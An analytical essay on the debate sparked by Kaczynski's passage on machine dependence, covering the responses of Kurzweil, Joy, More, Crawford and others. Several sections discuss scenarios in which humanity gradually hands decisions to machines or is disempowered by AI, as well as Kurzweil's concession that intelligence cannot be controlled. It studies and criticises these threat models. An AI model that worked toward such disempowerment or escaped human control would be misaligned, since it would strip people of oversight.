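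Kurzweil had told Molly that the gains justified the risk without saying how large the risk was. "Better than even" is the closest he comes to a number, and he offers no calculation to support it. The phrase is compatible with any chance of disaster from slight to nearly one in two. If the chance were nearly one in two, most people would want a much stronger argument for going ahead than a spiritual quest.

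Every item on Kurzweil's list is some form of destruction, so a society that gradually loses control of its machines, keeps everyone fed and then merges with the machines counts as having survived. Even a very high estimate of the odds of survival wouldn't reassure Kaczynski, who would regard some of those surviving societies as failures.

### Kaczynski's reply

Kaczynski later attacked Kurzweil's forecasts directly, though his target was *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil's 2005 sequel. In *The techies' wet-dreams*, part of his book *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski (2016) argues that competition will lead "self-propagating systems" to look after people only while doing so is to their advantage. He uses the term for governments, corporations and other groups that act mainly for their own survival and growth.

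He anticipates the objection that states already support many people who are of no use to them, such as the very old and prisoners serving life sentences. He says states do this because they still need the majority, who have compassion and also expect to grow old. That reason disappears once machines make everyone useless. For this to happen, machines only have to make better technical decisions than people do, at lower cost, and do not need to be generally intelligent.

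Kaczynski grants that human-machine hybrids may be feasible and might stay competitive for a time. But he argues that a hybrid will keep its human part only while that part is useful enough to justify maintaining it, and that competition will also eliminate traits that get in the way, such as "love, compassion, ethical feelings, esthetic appreciation, or desire for freedom". He says the same of minds uploaded into computers. He also applies the argument to the elite, which is a real change from the passage, where the elite stays in charge and decides what to do with everyone else.

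This objection addresses the weakest point in Kurzweil's answer, because his reason for merging was to keep pace. If people must add machine parts to stay competitive, they may later have to drop human parts for the same reason. Kurzweil partly agrees, since his character Molly has no neurons left in 2099 and asks why she would want any, given the maintenance. The two men disagree about whether what remains is still a person and whether it still cares about what people care about.

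Kaczynski is much too confident here. He says compassion evolved because hunting bands did better when their members helped one another. Hybrids who had to cooperate might need it for the same reason, yet he assumes that competition would remove it. His argument also requires competition so fierce that no group can keep anything it doesn't need. Governments and companies already spend a great deal on things that don't help them survive, and a few dominant ones, or a group of states that had agreed on limits, could spend more. He thinks such agreements can't last. His argument depends mostly on that political claim, which the comparison with biological evolution doesn't establish.

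Kurzweil doesn't seem to have replied to him. But *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil has predicted the opposite, that merged humans will be funnier, sexier and better at music, and will show "all the things that we value in humans to a greater degree". He gives no mechanism there that would protect these traits if they became a disadvantage. The same work notes that in 2009 he expected technology to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which didn't happen. The failed prediction matters because merging requires rapid progress in medicine and brain implants as well as in computing. If medicine and implants improve more slowly than computers, people could spend a long time dependent on a machine intelligence they haven't merged with.

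### What has changed since

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives the same basic answer with a closer date. He predicts that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of their brains to the cloud, so that AI becomes "an extension of ourselves" and not a competitor. He expects the non-biological part of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by then. Anyone who lost the connection would lose nearly all of their mental capacity, which is a more extreme dependence than the one in the passage. Kurzweil does not say in the introduction or first chapter who would run the cloud.

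Kurzweil also concedes that technology already produces results beyond human understanding for some tasks, and that survival is in question if people fail to manage the change. The Cato Institute's review of the book reports that he now expects some workers to be impossible to retrain. A larger safety net, possibly including a basic income, would support them, though he recognises that it wouldn't replace the sense of purpose that jobs provide. This concedes to Kaczynski the point on which the 1999 book was most optimistic. Merging with machines in the 2030s would also come late for people who lose their work before then.

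In 1999 Kurzweil told Molly that society already depended on its machines, but that they weren't yet intelligent enough for Kaczynski's scenario. They are now much closer to that level. By 2024 Kurzweil could list AI systems that wrote essays, passed bar exams and diagnosed cancer. Dependence has also deepened. He notes that smartphones and social media, which hardly existed in 2005, now connect most of the world's population. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any machine seizing power. In their view, economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human labour, and AI could remove that need.

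A law forbidding AI to govern would not be enough to prevent the dependence on machines that Kaczynski describes. People would drift into it by handing over one task at a time, so they would also need to keep the ability to take those tasks back.

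## How readers reacted, from Bill Joy to the present

Two philosophers reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* prominently in early 1999 and disagreed with Kurzweil about whether a machine can have a mind. McGinn (1999), *Hello, HAL*, reviewed it for The New York Times with two similar books and ranked it the best of the three. According to Tech Monitor, he faulted all three for relying too heavily on the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if its conversation passes for a person's. He also endorsed an argument by John Searle of Berkeley that following rules isn't enough for understanding. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who had written one of the other books, objected in a letter to the paper. Moravec (1999), *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, estimates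 that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work for each second of intelligent conversation.

Searle reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books that April without mentioning Kaczynski or the passage. He accepts all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power but denies that more power would make a computer conscious, just as a computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza.

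Kaczynski's argument isn't affected by Searle's objection that running a program doesn't make a machine conscious, because machines could take over a society's decisions without being conscious, so long as they decided well. The objection is a much bigger problem for Kurzweil's answer. If Searle is right, people who move their minds into software, as Molly has by 2099, have died and left behind programs that talk the way they did.

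### Joy reads the passage

In the autumn of 1998, Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was sitting with Searle in a hotel bar at Lake Tahoe when Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil and Searle resumed a debate they had just had on stage about conscious machines. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and it shook him to hear a man he respected argue that they were near. Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of the book. Joy felt sure that it understated the chance of a bad outcome, and the Unabomber's passage troubled him most.

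Joy had personal reasons to dismiss the passage. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. But he writes that calling Kaczynski a Luddite doesn't answer his argument, and he admits that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

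Joy then began handing friends the book, letting them read the passage, and watching them discover who had written it. He doesn't say how many friends he tried this on or what most of them said, so the anecdote doesn't show how many had agreed with the passage before they saw the name, or how many changed their minds afterwards.

Joy reports the answer of only one friend, Danny Hillis, who had cofounded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Joy flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Hillis and described the ideas he found disturbing. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He was talking about humans merging with machines, so this wasn't really an answer to Kaczynski. He had also made up his mind some time before, since Kurzweil's book quotes him as happy to take a silicon body if it would let him live to 200.

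Hillis may well be right about what will happen, but his prediction is an odd thing to find reassuring, because Kaczynski also expected the change to be gradual and people to get used to it. Hillis's reply applies equally whether people get used to the change because they have thought about it and decided that it's fine, or because they no longer remember the alternative.

### From dependence to self-replication

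Joy treats Kaczynski's scenario as a case of unintended consequences, like the overuse of antibiotics that produced resistant bacteria. This fits the drift into machine dependence, which nobody in the passage intends, but not the tiny elite, whose members act deliberately. Joy says little about them. He moves on to Moravec's book, in which Moravec predicts that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans couldn't afford to live. Joy then turns to a danger that the passage doesn't mention.

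Joy warns that, unlike bombs, engineered organisms, microscopic robots and intelligent robots might all be able to copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon also required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expects that knowledge alone will be enough to misuse the new technologies, so a small group or even one person could do enormous damage. He recalls a novel in which a molecular biologist releases a plague to avenge his family, and remarks that we're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

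Joy therefore begins the essay worried by Kaczynski's argument, but soon treats Kaczynski himself as an example of a different problem, the lone killer. Keeping dangerous knowledge from a lone killer would not stop a society from handing its decisions to machines one at a time. Joy's remedy mostly addresses lone killers, laboratory accidents and arms races.

Joy's remedy is relinquishment, which he defines as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model is the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons, which treaties on biological and chemical weapons later reinforced. He had considered building defences instead, but thought they would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. A shield of tiny machines that hunted rogue replicators might turn on living things, much as an immune system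 can attack its own body.

Joy admits that giving up dangerous technologies would be hard. Companies develop them for profit, and their civilian uses are hard to separate from military ones, so inspectors would need unprecedented access to commercial secrets. Scientists would need something like a Hippocratic oath and the courage to report colleagues. Joy's model, the renunciation of biological weapons, is less helpful than he suggests, because governments could give up those weapons without depriving citizens of products they want to buy.

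Joy says much less against merging with machines. He asks how likely people are to remain themselves, or even human, if they download themselves into their technology. He thinks a robotic existence would probably be unlike a human one in any sense we understand, and that "on this path our humanity may well be lost". He also doubts that near-immortality is the best utopia to aim for, and prefers the one that the French writer Jacques Attali calls fraternity, which is built on altruism.

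Joy doesn't explain what a person who merged with machines would lose, or when during a gradual replacement they would lose it. Kaczynski did propose a mechanism in 2016, arguing that competition would eliminate any human trait that wasn't useful enough to keep. Without a mechanism of some kind, Joy's objection is an intuition, though many people share it.

### Kurzweil and More reply

Joy's essay caused an uproar, and Kurzweil later cited a New York Times count of about ten thousand articles discussing it. In a panel discussion printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil says he included the dangers of technology in his second book because critics had faulted his first for neglecting them, and that Joy "picked up on the downside scenarios". In his own account, Joy gives Kaczynski much more of the credit.

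The philosopher Max More replied to Joy in May 2000 with the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. The essay is angry, but its main practical argument, which More says Kurzweil had already made, is strong. Six billion people will not all agree to give up technologies that offer wealth, health and military power, and if only the responsible ones do, the irresponsible will have those technologies to themselves. More also thinks relinquishment is wrong in principle, because billions of people are ill or hungry and everyone is ageing. He accuses Joy of reasoning like Pascal, who recommended belief in God because believing requires little sacrifice and not believing might mean losing everything. More argues that relinquishment seems a small sacrifice only if one ignores the people it would leave uncured.

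He then makes a stronger claim than he needs to. He writes that even if relinquishment did improve humanity's odds of survival, it wouldn't necessarily be the most ethical choice, because he finds mere survival inadequate. A person can reasonably decide that for themselves, but it's much harder to defend as a policy for six billion people, since most of them presumably want to survive.

More complains that Joy never discusses Kurzweil's merger scenario. Joy does remark on it, but only offhandedly. More advises absorbing computers as fast as possible, by connecting them to human bodies and building them into economic life and organisations, so that they become part of us and we don't end up competing with them. He doesn't mention Kaczynski. If he had discussed the passage, he would have needed to explain how building machines into every organisation differs from becoming unable to turn them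 off.

In October, Kurzweil published his own essay, *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He says he shares Joy's concerns and often ends up defending Joy in public debates against people who think the dangers are impossible, but he disagrees with Joy about how much to give up. He still rejects Kaczynski's wish to renounce all technology. He also rejects giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because many separate projects lead there as devices of every kind get smaller, and because a ban would push the work underground. He accepts what he calls "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

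Another of Kurzweil's reasons for going ahead is that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations", a phrase he repeats in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. This is uncomfortably close to Kaczynski's earlier claim that turning off the machines would amount to suicide. Kurzweil means losing to competitors and Kaczynski means starving, but in both cases people carry on because stopping would do them too much harm.

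He and Joy met again on a panel at Washington National Cathedral in November 2001. In Kurzweil (2001), *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?*, he imagines warning people in the eighteenth century about weapons that could destroy all mammalian life and about 100 million deaths in two world wars. He says they might well have chosen to relinquish technology, and life expectancy would have stayed at about 35. This is a good illustration of what people can lose through caution, but it is weak evidence about the next gamble, since only people whose earlier gambles succeeded are alive to describe them.

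Kurzweil called an outright ban "morally indefensible" and proposed instead that the government set up a programme on defensive technologies and ethical standards. Its budget would equal that of the country's main science and health research agencies, matching each dollar spent on new technology with one spent on protection. This was his most concrete suggestion for how to steer technology, a question he had left open in his dialogue with Molly.

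Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. He estimated in 2000 that antivirus measures had held the damage to less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. But programmers learned to stop viruses by trial and error, after some had got through. In *The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR*, a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) concedes that this approach won't work for dangers that could cause human extinction.

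By then the two men agreed more than their reputations suggested, although Boing Boing's *Kurzweil and Joy on the 21st century* (2003) had quoted Kurzweil calling relinquishment "completely ineffectual as a strategy". In the 2005 chapter, Kurzweil reports a private e-mail in which Joy said that people had misread him and that he had never intended broad relinquishment. Joy wanted narrower limits, such as a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology and an end to publishing the gene sequences of dangerous germs online. Kurzweil largely agrees, though he would exempt self-replicating machines built for defence, an idea close to the shield Joy feared. Joy had become a venture capitalist and was investing in nanotechnology for clean energy.

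Kurzweil also concedes in *The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR* that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", and that the safeguards he favours for nanotechnology won't work for AI at or above the human level. For readers who came to the debate through Kaczynski's passage, this concession is the more important one. Kurzweil and Joy had spent most of five years debating germs and tiny robots, but Kaczynski's three paragraphs are about intelligent machines, and Kurzweil had no fine-grained limit to suggest for those.

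### Later uses of the quotation

In October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, an American blogger who was reading the book posted, with almost no comment, part of the dialogue in which Kurzweil and Molly argue about whether terrorism works. Kurzweil's remark that terrorism is effective must have read very differently that month.

In a note in the 2010 edition of Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery*, the publisher, Feral House, says that Kurzweil and Joy had both expressed "regard" for his writing. It then quotes Joy as seeing merit in the reasoning in "[Kaczynski's writing]", where Joy had written "this single passage". The brackets show that someone changed the wording, but readers can't tell from them that Joy was referring to only three paragraphs.

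The publisher's other change is worse because it is unmarked. Joy writes that he could have been the next target, then that Kaczynski's actions were murderous and criminally insane, then that Kaczynski is clearly a Luddite. The publisher joins the first statement to the third and omits the condemnation without an ellipsis. An ellipsis does appear a few words later, where Joy has only a semicolon and nothing is missing. The note contains no quotations from Kurzweil.

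Kaczynski says in the same edition that he has no control over how the book is promoted and expects to find the promotion offensive. He uses Joy more accurately in his foreword. He names Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner to show that fear of technology isn't eccentric, and he acknowledges that they worry mainly about physical disaster and about machines replacing people. He adds that men who have devoted their lives to technology would be unlikely to fear it without good reason. But Joy became alarmed partly by reading Kaczynski, so his fear is weak as independent support for Kaczynski's views.

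*The Unabomber's Ethics* also ends its quotation of Joy's sentence before the words "this single passage", though it marks the cut and keeps his condemnation of Kaczynski. It treats Joy as an early case of a technologist who shared some of Kaczynski's worries. Its main criticism of Kaczynski is that he relies on an unstated ethical standard to get from his observations to his conclusions, one that counts the harms of technology heavily and the benefits hardly at all. Joy rejected that standard, since he believed that the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably. This helps to explain how he could accept much of Kaczynski's reasoning about machines but reject his call for revolution.

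Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, posted an extract from the passage as a quiz, removing the author's name, changing "machines" to "AI", and asking readers who had written it. *Quote quiz answer*, on The Roots of Progress, names Kaczynski and prints the first two paragraphs unaltered. Crawford had found the text in a 2009 essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, not in Kurzweil's book. Crawford's copy has the phrase "more and more of their decisions", as the Post's did.

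Crawford endorses Kelly's reply to the manifesto, that billions of people leave shacks much like Kaczynski's for cities because technology gives them more choices. This is a serious objection to the claim that technology destroys freedom, but it has less force against the paragraphs in the quiz. There Kaczynski argues that each step towards dependence will attract people because it brings better results, so he would expect people to choose technology. Crawford also leaves out the third paragraph, on the elite, where more choice for ordinary people would be most relevant.

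Kurzweil's version still circulates. Danaylov (2025), in *Did the Unabomber See the Singularity Coming?*, quotes the sentence with the single "more" that appears in Kurzweil's and Joy's copies, so he or his source probably took it from one of them. He calls Kaczynski's actions "monstrous and inexcusable" but says people shouldn't dismiss the critique entirely. He also suggests that Kaczynski was describing the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses our own. This seems wrong, or at least too generous, because the passage would apply just as well if machines improved slowly.

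### Whether to hide the author's name

Joy's readers in Wired, like his friends, learned who wrote the passage only after reading it. In his reply, Kurzweil similarly introduced the paragraph on the unity of technology with "One observer wrote" and only afterwards revealed that the observer was Kaczynski. He used the same device again in 2005. These later uses were plainly deliberate, whether or not the page layout in 1999 was.

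Crawford's justification is that people should judge ideas on their merits, regardless of who held them. The passage is easier to judge this way than most political writing because it contains no statistics or personal testimony that readers must take on trust, and they can compare its claims about how people behave with their own experience. Readers who see the author's name first may start looking for a flaw before they understand the argument.

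However, the surprise also helps Kaczynski. A reader who has been agreeing with the passage suddenly learns that the Unabomber wrote it, and is likely to remember this longer than anything about machines. He may conclude that Kaczynski is a neglected thinker after reading only three good paragraphs. The publisher's note in *Technological Slavery* encourages that conclusion, using the story of Joy's friends as evidence.

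*The Unabomber's Ethics* accepts that discussing Kaczynski's ideas risks making violence an effective way to spread them, but defends doing so because they are already widely known and the worst outcome is for them to remain so without careful criticism. This would justify Kurzweil and Joy only if they criticised what they quoted. Both did to some extent, but neither told readers that Kaczynski wanted a revolution to bring down industrial society. Joy was also uneasy about giving Kaczynski publicity. In a note he agrees with Gelernter, who said he would have told the newspapers not to print the manifesto and guessed he was glad they hadn't asked him.

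Hiding the name until the end of the passage seems fair, provided that the writer then immediately discloses Kaczynski's name, the killings and his call for revolution. Writers most often leave out the revolution, but readers need to know about it to see that they can accept the argument about dependence without accepting what Kaczynski did with it. It's less clear that hiding the name is necessary. Danaylov and *The Unabomber's Ethics* both put the Unabomber in their titles and still take his argument seriously, though people who choose to write about him are hardly typical readers. Neither Joy nor Crawford reports comparing people who knew who the author was with people who didn't. An easy test would be to give the passage to a group of readers, tell half of them who wrote it, and ask them all whether they agree.
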